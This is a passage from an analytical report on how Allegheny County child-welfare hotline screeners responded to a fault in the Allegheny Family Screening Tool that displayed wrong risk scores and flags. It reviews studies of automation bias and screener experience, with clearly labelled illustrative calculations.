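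Recalculating the scores may not have corrected every input. The meaning of the public-benefits data had changed since the developers built Version 1, and running the old model with working queries would not by itself have fixed that. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped those data from Version 2, along with most of the behavioral-health inputs.

A more serious possibility is that screening decisions affected the assessed scores. This isn't discussed in the papers, but it follows from their statement that adults' roles and information can change between the original calculation and the recalculation. When screeners send a referral to investigation, someone visits the home and may discover a new partner with a criminal record or identify a different perpetrator. If the recalculation used this information, the investigation could have raised the assessed score. When screeners close a referral,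 nobody visits, so the file is less likely to change.

An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose 200 referrals all correctly show a score of 12, and screeners send 80 to investigation and close 120. In 40 of the 80 homes, investigators record another adult with a long history, which raises the recalculated score to 15. A researcher would now classify those 40 referrals as underscored and find that screeners had sent every one to investigation. The other 160 would count as correctly scored, and screeners sent only 40 of those, or 25 percent. Screeners would appear extremely good at spotting scores that were too low, even though every score they saw was correct.

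The real effect is probably much smaller, since De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to the false zeros. They support this with a chart of the six yes-or-no inputs that most often disagreed, comparing how often each was 0 at the time of the call and 0 on recalculation. The chart isn't conclusive, because a fact that an investigator added after the call would also be 0 at first and 1 later.

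Researchers could check this by recalculating each score from the records as they stood on the day of the call. They could also recalculate scores for calls received after the fault ended in February 2019, because the fault could not have caused any mismatch in those scores. Cheng and Chouldechova treat the shown and assessed scores as identical from that date and do not report such a test.

### Outcomes exist only for investigated families

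Because the assessed score is uncertain, Fogliato and colleagues also looked at whether investigators accepted the family for service or reopened an earlier case. Underscored referrals led to one of these outcomes more often than correctly scored referrals with the same assessed score. This supports the view that the underscored families were at higher risk.

But screeners chose which referrals investigators saw, and a low score could have changed how they chose. Imagine two identical groups of 100 families, each including 30 that would receive services if investigated. For the first group, the screen correctly shows a score of 18. Screeners send 75 families to investigators, including 27 of the 30, and investigators accept 36 percent of those sent for services. For the second group, the screen wrongly shows 12, so screeners want a more convincing call before acting. They send 50 families,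 including 24 of the 30, and investigators accept 48 percent. The underscored group appears riskier although the two groups are the same, and screeners have missed three more families who needed help.

This can't fully explain the Allegheny results, because screeners there investigated more of the referrals that were scored too low. But it means the acceptance rate can't show exactly how much riskier those families were. The rate also shares a weakness with the assessed score, since both can depend on what an investigator finds. If the same findings led to services and raised the recalculated score, the two measures would agree partly because they drew on the same visit.

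The outcome data cover 6,255 of the 10,946 referrals made while the tool was in use. Screeners closed the other 4,691, and any errors of omission are among those. A later report about the same child could reveal some of them, and the Stanford evaluators used reports within 60 days for a similar purpose.

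## When the score was too low: how screeners compensated

When the fault made a score too low, screeners often investigated the family anyway. This is the clearest finding from the scoring fault, and it holds in both comparisons described above, at equal shown scores and at equal assessed scores. Screeners therefore avoided many, but not all, of the errors of omission that automation bias would have produced.

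### Referrals with the same score on the screen

De-Arteaga and colleagues grouped referrals by the score screeners saw and compared how often screeners sent them for investigation. Among referrals with displayed scores from 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the score was too low, but only about 30 percent when it was correct or too high. Screeners saw similar scores in all these cases, so they must have been responding to something else.

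Screeners sent about 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest shown scores to an investigator, but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest assessed scores. The low-scoring families they chose were therefore mostly ones whose scores should have been higher, which means screeners weren't simply investigating low-scoring families to be safe. Across the whole scale, their decisions followed the assessed score, which they never saw, more closely than the shown score.

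Investigators' decisions support the same conclusion. In the 11 to 15 band, investigators accepted for service more than half of the underscored referrals that screeners sent on, compared with 15 percent of the others. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's overall acceptance rate of 21 percent, probably because the chart also counts referrals that investigators connected to an existing case, as a similar chart in the 2022 paper does.

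These percentages are not adjusted for the type of allegation or anything else about the case. Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for such differences in a later sample and still found a gap of about 12 percentage points when the shown scores were equal.

Screeners also closed about 40 percent of the underscored referrals in that band. If a closed referral was half as likely as an investigated one to involve a family that needed services, or about one in four, then screeners found about 30 such families and missed about 10 for every 100 underscored referrals. The real number missed is unknown.

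### Referrals with the same assessed score

Among referrals with the same assessed score, screeners also investigated underscored ones more often than correctly scored ones. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a coefficient of +0.530 for a score that was too low, after adjusting for the month, the screener and the types of allegation.

A coefficient in a logistic regression is a change in log-odds, so raising e to that power gives the multiple by which the odds change. Here e^0.530 is about 1.7, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 1.9. Take a referral with a 57 percent chance of investigation, the overall rate while the tool was in use:

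- The odds are 0.57 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.33.
- Multiplying by 1.7 gives odds of about 2.25.
- Odds of 2.25 correspond to a chance of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69 percent.

The average difference was smaller than these 12 points. The researchers estimated it at 9.3 points using a linear model, which gives the change in percentage points directly. Multiplying the odds by the same amount changes the probability of investigation less when a screener was already almost certain to investigate or close the referral.

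The second regression covers only referrals that screeners sent to investigation. Its outcome is whether investigators accepted the family for service or reopened an earlier case. The coefficient for a score that was too low was +1.015, which multiplies the odds of that outcome by about 2.8. The linear version gives a difference of 17.3 percentage points.

Screeners sent on a larger share of these referrals, and investigators opened cases for a larger share of those sent on. The families therefore probably had more serious problems than their assessed scores indicated, which fits the evidence that the fault did not occur at random. If screeners had just become less selective, they would have sent on weaker cases, and investigators would have opened cases for a smaller share of them.

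But the same results don't rule out that the low scores had some influence. Screeners investigated underscored referrals 9 percentage points more often, while investigators who visited those families opened or reopened a case 17 percentage points more often. If the families were that much more troubled, screeners who saw no score might have investigated even more of them. We can't tell from these two figures, because the first covers all referrals and the second covers only those that screeners selected for investigation.

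In the model that used the size of the error, the chance of investigation rose as the shown score fell further below the assessed score, up to a gap of about five points, and then stayed roughly constant. Screeners might have had no more evidence in the cases with the largest errors, or a very low score might have offset some of what they found in the file.

### When the mandatory flag was missing

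A missing flag could be more serious than a low score, because it removed a safeguard as well as a warning. The fault removed the flag from more than two-thirds of the referrals that should have had one.

Even so, Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners investigated flag-level referrals at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues grouped these referrals by the score shown and found that the investigation rate also varied little. Even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to investigate the referral as one that displayed the flag.

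The regression is consistent with this for the 86 percent of referrals with a missing flag that also had a score that was too low. The coefficient for a missing flag is −0.220, which alone would cut the odds of investigation by about 20 percent. Adding the +0.530 for a score that was too low gives a combined effect of +0.310, which raises the odds by about 36 percent compared with a correctly scored and flagged referral.

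The table shows how the terms combine, using an illustrative 75 percent chance of investigation for a correctly scored and flagged referral. It leaves out the 113 flag-level referrals whose scores were too high.

| Referral that merited a flag | Number | Change in log-odds | Chance of investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score, flag shown | 498 | 0 | 75% |
| Score too low, flag shown | 333 | +0.530 | 84% |
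| Score too low, flag missing | 1,682 | +0.310 | 80% |
| Correct score, flag missing | 223 | −0.220 | 71% |

The average is 78 percent for the two groups with a flag and 79 percent for the two without. The raw rates can be almost equal even though the coefficient for a missing flag is negative, because most of the unflagged referrals belonged to a group that screeners were already more inclined to investigate.

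Fogliato and colleagues base their conclusion that screeners avoided errors of omission on the sum of +0.310. This sum compares the third row with the first, and shows that families whose scores were too low and who had no flag were no less likely to be investigated than correctly scored families with a flag. Comparing the third row with the second is a better way to measure the effect of the missing flag, because the score was too low in both. The chance of investigation falls from 84 percent with the flag to 80 percent without it.

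The linear model estimates that a missing flag lowered the investigation rate by 4.5 percentage points, which would mean almost 90 fewer investigations across the 1,958 referrals that lost their flag. The estimate is uncertain because families that lost the flag may have differed from those that kept it. However, the coefficient became more negative, at −0.373, when the researchers accounted for the size of the scoring error. The flat raw rate is reassuring about how these families fared overall, but it doesn't show that the missing flag had no effect.

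### Why low scores did not do more harm

Before August 2016, when screeners had no score, they investigated 65 percent of the referrals that would have merited a flag. When the tool was faulty, they still had the sources they had used before, and the papers point to two of them.

Screeners could still consult the county's records, which the fault did not affect. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that screeners had time to inspect these records, and that those who had worked at the hotline before the tool was introduced already knew how to interpret them. It probably also helped that screeners usually read some of the file before generating the score.

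Screeners could also have learned about the family from the call, since Version 1 ignored the allegation. But the call alone would explain the pattern only if callers reported worse problems in underscored families than in other families with the same shown score. The records explain it more directly, because screeners could still look up the facts that the queries missed. Neither paper reports which files screeners opened or what callers said in detail, so we can't tell how much the records and the call each contributed.

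These sources explain why the investigation rate for unflagged referrals did not fall sharply, but not why it was higher than before the tool existed.

Screeners could compensate partly because most of the unflagged referrals still displayed high scores. Apart from the roughly 10 percent that Fogliato and colleagues describe as off by more than five points, these referrals would have displayed at least a 13, and 276 displayed an 18 or more. A screener who saw a 16 instead of a 19 still received most of the warning. The result is therefore weaker evidence that people can resist a wrong score, since many of the scores were wrong but not very misleading.

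That can't account for the flat rate among referrals with very low shown scores. But a score can fall that far only if the model is missing a lot of information about the family, which usually means the file contained a lot. These may have been the families whose records were the most alarming to read.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool also led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general. If so, that would have helped even on referrals whose own scores were wrong. A randomized trial at another agency offers some indirect support. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, analyzed the notes that child-welfare teams wrote while discussing referrals and found signs that access to a score led the teams to consider changes in a family's circumstances in light of its history. But the trial did not involve a scoring fault like Allegheny's, and its workers decided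 in groups.

The county's new rule requiring field screens for frequently reported families is another possible explanation, although the researchers don't discuss it. If staff counted a family's earlier referrals from its actual record, the rule would still have applied when the model had a false zero. Some families whose scores were too low could then have received a visit because of the rule, not because a screener judged the score too low.

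Screeners also have strong reasons to worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that missing a risk can end in a child's death, whereas an unneeded investigation burdens the family. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that this caution may be why staff did not close referrals just because the score was low. Caution alone can't explain the results, though, because it would have led screeners to investigate more low-scoring families of every kind. They also needed some way to tell which families' scores were too low.

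### Judging the family or spotting the mistake

The data support only the claim that screeners judged these families partly on evidence other than the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues go further when they write that screeners were "seemingly able to identify" that the score underestimated the risk.

A screener could accept a score of 12 as a fair estimate of long-run risk and still recommend an investigation because the current call was alarming.

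The fault lasted thirty months without screeners knowing about it, so it is also unlikely that many of them recognized the wrong scores. If they had regularly recognized and reported such scores, the county would probably have had reason to check the model's inputs much earlier. Some screeners may still have suspected that individual scores were wrong, but the decision data can't show this.

To find out whether screeners noticed that a score was too low or simply relied on other information, a study could ask them to record a provisional decision before seeing the score and to say afterward whether they thought the score was wrong. If the provisional decisions already favored investigating the families whose scores were too low, screeners could have compensated for the errors without noticing them.

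The arrangement is safer if screeners can recognize a bad score, since they might then catch one even when they are in a hurry. If they compensate only by forming their own view of the family, they have to do so on every referral, because a 4 produced by false zeros looks exactly like a correct 4.

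## When the score was too high: the approval flag and signs of deference

A score that was too high could lead a screener to make an error of commission, sending an investigator to a family that didn't need one. A screener might take a mild complaint more seriously after seeing a 17 than after seeing a 12. The screen might also show the mandatory flag, which meant that closing the referral required a supervisor's approval. The flag made closing a referral harder for every screener, including those who gave the score no credence and so wouldn't be swayed by a high number.

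There is much more evidence about the score, which was too high on 2,652 referrals, than about the approval flag, which wrongly appeared on only 41.

### When the number was too high

Among referrals with the same assessed score, screeners investigated those with an inflated score slightly more often than those with a correct one. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.174 (95 percent interval 0.071 to 0.277), which multiplies the odds of investigation by about 1.2, enough to raise a 57 percent chance to about 61 percent. Their linear model gives an average difference of 2.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the difference they found for scores that were too low.

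Investigators accepted families whose scores were too high for service, or reopened an earlier case, at least as often as they did for comparable families with correct scores (coefficient 0.203, interval −0.033 to 0.439). The rate should have been lower if screeners had sent the extra families to investigation only because of their inflated scores. The researchers conclude that the extra investigations may have been warranted and that there is little evidence of automation bias in screeners' use of the scores.

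The outcome data are a weak check, though, because there were only about 64 extra investigations (2.4 percent of 2,652 referrals). If screeners sent half of the overscored referrals to investigators, and a third of those would normally lead to a case, the share leading to a case would have fallen by less than two percentage points even if none of the extra investigations had led to one. A small difference in risk between the families could easily hide a drop of that size. The linear model suggests there was such a difference, since investigators opened cases 4.8 percentage points more often for overscored families. Their slightly higher risk may explain some of the extra investigations, but nobody can tell how many.

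Two of the researchers' additional checks leave some doubt. When they refitted the model at each score in turn, they found extra investigations among referrals with low assessed scores but almost none among those with high ones. The investigation rate changes most with the assessed score at the low end, so a wrong score could mislead screeners most there. They might have found a family with an assessed score of 4 noticeably more worrying when the screen showed a 9. The researchers accept that this might be some degree of automation bias.

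They also fitted a model that used the size of the error. The further the shown score rose above the assessed score, the more likely screeners were to investigate, while the share of investigations that led to a case stayed about the same. We would expect the steady rise in investigations if higher scores influenced screeners. The unchanged share is harder to explain that way, because larger errors should then have led screeners to investigate weaker reports, and fewer of those should have led to a case.

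De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals with similar displayed scores. Screeners picked out many of the families whose scores were too low, but the highest band of scores was the only one in which they clearly investigated overscored families less often than correctly scored ones. The researchers found this asymmetry somewhat surprising. Part of the reason may be that the errors were small. Given how closely decisions generally followed the score, two extra points should change the investigation rate by only about three percentage points, which would be hard to see in a chart.

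An inflated score may also be harder to recognize from the file. Screeners could find the reports and removals missing from a score that was too low in ClientView, but a score may be too high because the model missed something reassuring, which is not always obvious. For example, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families. If the query missed those benefits, the score would have gone up, but few screeners would see a food-stamp record and decide the family was safer than the score suggested.

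In the county's survey, more than 60 percent of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records further when the score was high. Most of them explained that they had already searched or that the score drew on the same data.

### The 41 wrong flags

The two papers on the fault seem to disagree about the flag. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff investigated 66 percent of flagged referrals but only 57 percent of wrongly flagged ones. They took this as a sign that staff could recognize and override many of the wrong flags, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. In 2022, the same three researchers compared wrongly flagged referrals with unflagged ones of similar assessed risk and found signs of deference.

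Both findings can be true. Staff investigated 57 of every 100 wrongly flagged families, compared with 66 of every 100 correctly flagged ones, which suggests that they used information other than the flag. But suppose they would have investigated 44 of every 100 wrongly flagged families if no flag had appeared (the 44 is invented). The flag would then have led to 13 extra investigations per 100 of these families. To find out whether the flag influenced staff, one has to know what they would have done without it.

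In the 2022 regression, the coefficient for a wrong flag is 0.721. Fogliato and colleagues add the 0.174 for an inflated score because 33 of the 41 referrals also showed a score that was too high. The sum, 0.895, multiplies the odds of investigation by about 2.4. Staff investigated 49 percent of all referrals that did not merit a flag, and an effect of this size would raise that to about 70 percent.

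The sum has a p-value of 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about 2 percent of the time. That would count as statistically significant in many studies, but the researchers used a stricter threshold of 0.01. The flag's own coefficient is less certain, with a 95 percent interval from −0.021 to 1.464.

The outcomes of the investigations also suggest deference. Among referrals that staff sent to investigation, those with a wrong flag led to an opened or reopened case much less often than similar referrals without one (coefficient −1.445). The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because if the 41 families had simply been safer than their assessed scores indicated, investigators would have opened fewer cases, but staff should also have investigated fewer of the families.

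A handful of different decisions would erase both of these estimates. In the linear models, the wrong flag's estimated effect is 13.3 percentage points more investigations and 19.1 points fewer cases. Across 41 referrals, 13.3 points is five or six extra investigations. If staff investigated about 27 of the 41, 19.1 points is about five fewer cases. The fall in cases passes the 0.01 significance threshold in the linear model but narrowly misses it in the logistic one. The researchers describe the result only as a hint that the flag might have caused errors of commission.

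The more reassuring finding from 2020 is just as uncertain. If the 57 percent also came from about 41 referrals, its margin of error is around 15 points, and 66 percent falls well within that range. The data therefore can't show that staff treated wrong flags differently from right ones.

The estimated 4.5-point drop in investigations among the nearly 2,000 referrals that lost their flag is a better guide to the size of the flag's effect. A flag might have a larger effect on families who don't merit one, because staff would have investigated most of the others without it. But an effect of 13 points is much less certain than one of 4 or 5.

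### Why a default can work without trust in the score

Allegheny County wrote in 2019 that the flag made investigation the default but did not oblige staff to investigate. A supervisor who disagreed had to override the flag and justify the decision in writing. Under the current rules, the software sets the decision to "screen in" for high-risk referrals (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

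A busy supervisor who thinks the score is worthless could still send a flagged referral to investigation when the case is a toss-up, because that takes less effort than closing it. Sending the family to investigation requires no explanation, but to close the referral the supervisor has to agree with the screener that closing it is safe and then write out the reasons. The supervisor doesn't have to do the investigation either. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) explains that screened-in referrals go to an investigator in a regional office. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool.

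The county also reviews overrides, so a supervisor who closes a flagged referral, unlike one who follows the flag, leaves a written reason that someone may later question. Having to answer to others generally reduces automation bias, but that benefit may depend on people having to defend whichever choice they make, because agreeing with the tool is safer when they have to explain only their disagreements.

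Fear of blame could push staff the same way. If a child is badly hurt after a supervisor closes a flagged referral, there will be a record that the supervisor rejected the tool's recommendation to investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that screeners do not learn what happens to families after their recommendations, except in very rare cases when a child dies and the agency identifies a mistake. Staff may therefore hear about a screen-out that ended in a death but never about an investigation that upset a family needlessly. Neither study of the fault measured this fear, so its effect on the 41 wrongly flagged referrals is unknown.

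There is also reason to doubt that the default had much effect. In the ethical review that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published in 2017, Dare and Gambrill noted that people in the helping professions tend to regard failing to act as less harmful than acting wrongly, for example by removing a child from her family. An investigation is a much smaller step than a removal, but a supervisor who thinks this way might be quicker to close a doubtful referral.

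If staff followed the default mainly because overriding it takes effort, they should also follow it more often when they are busy. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an undated manuscript, found the opposite in an unnamed northeastern county whose tool has nearly identical rules. Staff closed more high-scoring referrals when the workload was heavy, apparently to keep the number of investigations manageable. But the manuscript counts any score of 15 or more as high, so the default did not apply to many of those referrals.

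The way to reduce unwarranted deference depends on its cause. Teaching screeners about the model's errors might help those who trust high scores too much, but similar training would do little for a supervisor who already distrusts the score and doesn't want to write a justification or take the blame. In that case, the county would have to change the rule, for instance by requiring a short written reason for every decision on a flagged referral, including a decision to investigate.

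### How often staff overrode the flag

In its 2019 list of frequently asked questions, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services addresses whether caseworkers would be afraid to "defy the score." It answers that supervisors make the screening decisions and have full discretion, whatever the score. As evidence, it points out that staff investigated only 63 percent of flagged referrals in the tool's first full year, and still investigated about 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest scores. The department's official policy, set out in 2017, was that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgment.

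These figures show that staff often overrode the flag, but not whether anyone was afraid to. A supervisor who closed four of every ten flagged referrals might have closed five without the approval rule. The answer also leaves out the screener, who must first decide whether to recommend closing a flagged referral. Some screeners later told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool.

Three published figures put the override rate at between a third and two-fifths:

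| Period | Source | Flagged referrals investigated | Flagged referrals closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to December 2017 | De-Arteaga and colleagues | 66% | 34% |
| First full year of use | Allegheny County Department of Human Services | 63% | 37% |
| December 2016 to November 2018 | Allegheny County Department of Human Services | 61% | 39% |

Other counts are lower. In its 2024 summary of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the flags. In the 2022 paper on the fault, staff closed 23 percent of the referrals that merited a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. The sources cover different months and probably exclude different referrals, so the range is weak evidence that behavior changed over time.

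The 2018 study also provides some evidence that screeners did not defer to the score. Screeners rated each referral from 1 to 3 for risk and from 1 to 3 for the threat to the child's safety, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. Screening decisions followed the product more closely than the AFST score. Chouldechova and colleagues suggested that screeners were reluctant to trust the score partly because they did not know why the model classified a particular case as high-risk.

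In 2019, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services was concerned that staff overrode the flag too often. It called the default a "nudge," reported that the nudge had led to only minimal additional agreement with the model, and was considering a stronger approach. The investigation rate rose more at the flag than elsewhere on the scale. Staff investigated 42 percent of medium-scoring referrals, 47 percent of unflagged high-scoring ones and 61 percent of flagged ones. But flagged families also had the highest placement scores, so the increase from 47 to 61 percent does not measure the nudge's effect.

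The county attributed many overrides to the children's ages. Flagged referrals often concerned older children with long child-welfare histories, and screeners did not consider the complaint abuse or neglect. Hospital records showed that such children had a higher risk of serious injury. Among children with a placement score of 20, 0.65 percent had a hospital visit for a self-inflicted injury or suicide attempt, compared with 0.03 percent of those with a score of 1.

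A child-welfare investigation may not help a teenager in that position much, and the county said it should consider steering such young people toward other services. A supervisor could therefore believe a flag was correct and still have a good reason to override it. The override rate combines doubts about the score with doubts about whether an investigation would help, which also limits what it can show about deference.

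The county's 2024 summary says that supervisors "regularly" override the high-risk and low-risk defaults in the tool's later versions, but it gives no rate. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, staff need explicit approval to close a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-risk one.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that staff sent a substantially larger share of high-risk children to investigation after the county introduced Version 2. Meanwhile, the chance that investigators would accept a screened-in child for service fell by 8 percentage points. This resembles the pattern for the 41 wrong flags, on a much larger scale. But acceptance also fell for Child Protective Services referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score, and the county's summary describes the two relative declines as similar. Other changes in policy or circumstances could therefore account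 for much, and perhaps all, of the fall.

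## Experienced, new and temporary screeners

Many of the screeners who compensated for wrong scores had done the job before the tool was introduced. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff hired after the launch would do so equally well. Cheng and Chouldechova compared screeners with different levels of experience and found that newer screeners followed the score somewhat more closely but compensated for scores that were too low about as well as their senior colleagues did.

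### The three groups

The study covers 28,736 discretionary referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. Junior screeners started after the launch and handled at least 300 referrals. The researchers classed everyone else as temporary, mainly because the county hires temporary workers to help with caseloads.

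| Group | Screeners | Referrals | Average shown score, to July 2018 | Average assessed score, to July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 11,680 (41%) | 13.5 | 14.6 |
| Junior | 16 | 9,803 (34%) | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| Temporary | 49 | 7,253 (25%) | 13.1 | 14.2 |

The similar averages suggest that the groups handled families of similar long-run risk. However, supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners, and the scores don't capture that complexity. The temporary group is also a mixture that, by the study's definition, could include someone who had covered occasional shifts since before 2016.

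Staff screened in 42 percent of these referrals, well below the 57 percent Fogliato and colleagues reported for an overlapping period. Both studies count each referral once, so counting children instead of referrals is unlikely to be the main reason published rates differ.

The researchers used a linear model and adjusted for the month, the supervisor, the types of allegation, the people involved and whether the caller was legally required to report. They did not adjust for most of the family history in the county's records.

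### Senior screeners investigated more

At every shown score, senior screeners sent more referrals to investigation than the other two groups. Writing S for the shown score, the adjusted differences from senior screeners, in percentage points, were:

- junior screeners: −9.95 + 0.31·S
- temporary screeners: −3.18 − 0.07·S

At a risk score of 5, junior screeners were about 8 percentage points less likely than senior screeners to screen a referral in. At a score of 20, the gap was about 4 percentage points. Temporary screeners were 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to screen a referral in across the whole scale.

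Supervisors seem to account for much of the gap between senior screeners and junior or temporary ones. At a score of 13, junior and temporary screeners both screened in about 12 percentage points less often than senior screeners before adjustment, but only about 4 points less often after adjustment for month and supervisor. Senior screeners may have worked more often with supervisors who favored investigation. Also adjusting for the details of the case raised the gap for junior screeners to 6 points.

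The remaining gap could reflect the harder cases that supervisors gave to senior staff, or things callers said that are missing from the data. Senior screeners could also have been more cautious. But the Stanford evaluation found that 11 long-serving screeners, apparently the same people, had sent the same share of children to investigation as their colleagues before the tool was introduced. If they were unusually cautious by temperament, the gap should have been visible then.

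### How closely each group followed the score

Each extra point in the displayed score raised the chance of investigation by 0.78 percentage points for senior screeners, 1.09 for junior screeners and 0.71 for temporary ones. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15, 21 and 13 percentage points, respectively. The difference of 0.31 between junior and senior screeners is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.03 to 0.59. The difference was also significant in a logistic regression.

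Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners, mainly because they closed many more of the low-scoring referrals. They did not agree with high scores more often, since they investigated fewer referrals than senior screeners even at a score of 20.

Cheng and Chouldechova expected senior screeners to rely less on the tool, because earlier research had linked expertise in a field to less use of algorithmic advice. They read the result as consistent with junior screeners relying slightly more on the score. The temporary screeners don't fit this explanation well, because their decisions followed the score no more closely than those of senior staff. The researchers suggest that people who rarely use the tool may not come to depend on it, but they could not test this. Alternatively, some temporary screeners may also have learned the job without a score.

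The junior screeners' closer match with the score doesn't prove that the score influenced them more. A screener who ignored the score but gave a lot of weight to family history would also appear to follow it, because the model uses that history. The difference could also come from how complex cases were assigned. If supervisors gave senior screeners the most worrying of the low-scoring referrals, those screeners would investigate more low-scoring referrals and appear less responsive to the score.

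Timing may also explain some or all of the difference, although the researchers don't discuss this. Decisions followed the shown score much more closely after the fault ended. Among referrals about Black and white children, with the same adjustments, each additional point on the score went with a rise in the screen-in rate of 0.57 percentage points up to July 2018 and 1.89 percentage points from February 2019. By then, the scores were correct and the county had introduced Version 2 with its new defaults.

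Junior screeners probably handled a larger share of their referrals in the later period than senior screeners did, because some of them had not yet been hired in the earlier one. The statistical tests cover 60 screeners up to July 2018 and 76 over the whole study, so 16 appear only later, and probably none of them were senior. If 60 percent of the junior screeners' referrals and 36 percent of the senior screeners' came from the later period, that alone would produce a difference of about 0.31 points, even if both groups responded to the score the same way at any given time. Comparing the groups separately before and after the fault ended would show whether this happened.

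### Why junior screeners did not make more errors

To study wrong scores, the researchers used the 14,475 referrals up to July 2018 that have both a shown and an assessed score. Among referrals with the same shown score, staff investigated those whose score was too low 12.3 percentage points more often than those scored correctly. This repeats the finding by De-Arteaga and colleagues, partly with the same referrals. Staff investigated referrals whose score was too high 3.7 percentage points less often than those scored correctly, so they made up for some errors in both directions.

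The next table divides the 12,981 referrals without a flag by the screener's experience. Each figure compares incorrectly scored referrals to correctly scored ones that had the same displayed score and went to the same group of screeners.

| Group | Score too low | Score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | +13.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Junior | +14.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Temporary | +14.0 points | −1.5 points |

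When the score was too low, the groups' results were almost identical. The 1-point difference between junior and senior screeners has a margin of error of about 5 points, based on the published standard errors. Junior screeners are therefore unlikely to have been more than about a third less able to compensate than senior screeners, but the data can't rule out a smaller gap. None of the figures for inflated scores differs significantly from zero.

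It may seem odd that junior screeners followed the score more closely without also following its errors more. But comparing referrals with the same shown score can't reveal whether they did. Suppose a senior screener's chance of investigating rises by 1 percentage point for each point on the screen and by 4 for each point of risk visible in the file. For a junior screener, the figures are 2 and 4. A family that should have a 15 appears with a 12:

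- Compared with a family whose correct score is 12, this family's file shows three more points of risk, so both screeners are 12 percentage points more likely to investigate.
- Compared with a family that correctly appears with a 15, the screen shows three points less, so the senior screener is 3 percentage points less likely to investigate and the junior screener 6.

In this example, the wrong score influences the junior screener twice as much, but a table like the one above would show no difference between the two screeners. Comparing screeners by experience at equal assessed scores would show the difference, but the researchers did not do this.

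Even that comparison might not have found a difference, because most of the errors were small. If junior screeners gave each point of the displayed score an extra 0.31 percentage points of weight, a three-point error would make them only about 1 percentage point less likely to investigate than senior screeners. A study with a margin of error of 5 percentage points would probably not detect that difference.

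The table suggests that junior screeners used the other evidence about as much as senior ones did. All the groups heard the calls and could open the same correct records in ClientView. Supervisors may also have reduced the effect of any difference in skill. If a junior screener overlooked an earlier removal and the supervisor noticed it, the referral would still have gone to investigation, and the correction would count as the junior screener's in the data.

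### Flagged referrals

Cheng and Chouldechova analyzed the 1,494 flagged referrals separately because staff needed a supervisor's permission to close them. Staff investigated 63 percent of these referrals, and the displayed score had no statistically significant relationship with the decision. This is weak evidence that the exact score didn't matter, because flagged referrals can only display an 18, 19 or 20. The estimated effect, 2.3 percentage points for each additional point of score, was larger than for unflagged referrals but much less precise.

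Staff investigated junior screeners' flagged referrals an estimated 11 percentage points less often than senior screeners', although the margin of error is also about 11 points. If the tool's strongest recommendation swayed newer screeners most, staff should have investigated their flagged referrals more often than senior screeners'.

Staff investigated senior screeners' flagged referrals 5.2 percentage points less often when the score was inflated than when it was correct. Junior and temporary screeners' referrals showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that senior screeners may have been better at giving supervisors good reasons to close a referral, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

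The senior screeners' result probably depends on very few decisions. About one in ten flagged referrals had an inflated score in Fogliato and colleagues' sample. The same proportion here would mean about 150 referrals, of which senior screeners handled perhaps 60. Three decisions would be about 5.2 percent of those 60. The standard error of 1.7 points looks too small for so few cases. The method used to calculate it accounts for similarity among each screener's decisions, but it tends to understate uncertainty when a group has only 11 people.

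### Whether the skill of reading records could be lost

Cheng and Chouldechova do not say which group decided better, because they have no reliable record of which children were maltreated. By closing more low-scoring referrals, junior screeners may have spared families needless investigations, but they may also have closed some referrals that a more experienced screener would have recognized as dangerous.

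The researchers nonetheless worry about what agencies could lose as experienced staff leave. Senior screeners had learned to find and interpret the records by making decisions without a score. Screeners who have always had one may get less practice. Turnover in child welfare is high, so an office could eventually have nobody who learned to screen without a score. If another fault then produced thousands of low scores, screeners might be less able to compensate for them. The researchers recommend training that preserves this knowledge and teaches staff what the tool can't do, and they want agencies to encourage staff to share what they know and speak candidly about the tool.

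Their own results give this concern only limited support. Junior screeners did not compensate noticeably less than senior ones for low scores, which is the skill that matters most. But senior screeners handled two-fifths of the office's referrals, and junior screeners could learn from them or ask them about a confusing file. The result might not hold if those senior colleagues left.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of learning the job with a score from the effect of being new to it. New screeners might rely on any available guidance at first, then rely on it less with practice. The researchers propose measuring years of experience with the tool separately from years without it. If the junior screeners' decisions still followed the score more closely after five or ten years, that would suggest learning the job with a score had a lasting effect.

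An agency could test the skill more directly, without putting any child at risk, by giving screeners old referrals with the scores removed or deliberately changed. This would be particularly useful for staff hired since Version 2 was introduced in late 2018, because they learned the job with Version 2's default decisions already on the screen, and the comparison of wrong scores includes none of their decisions.

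## What screeners say they do with the score

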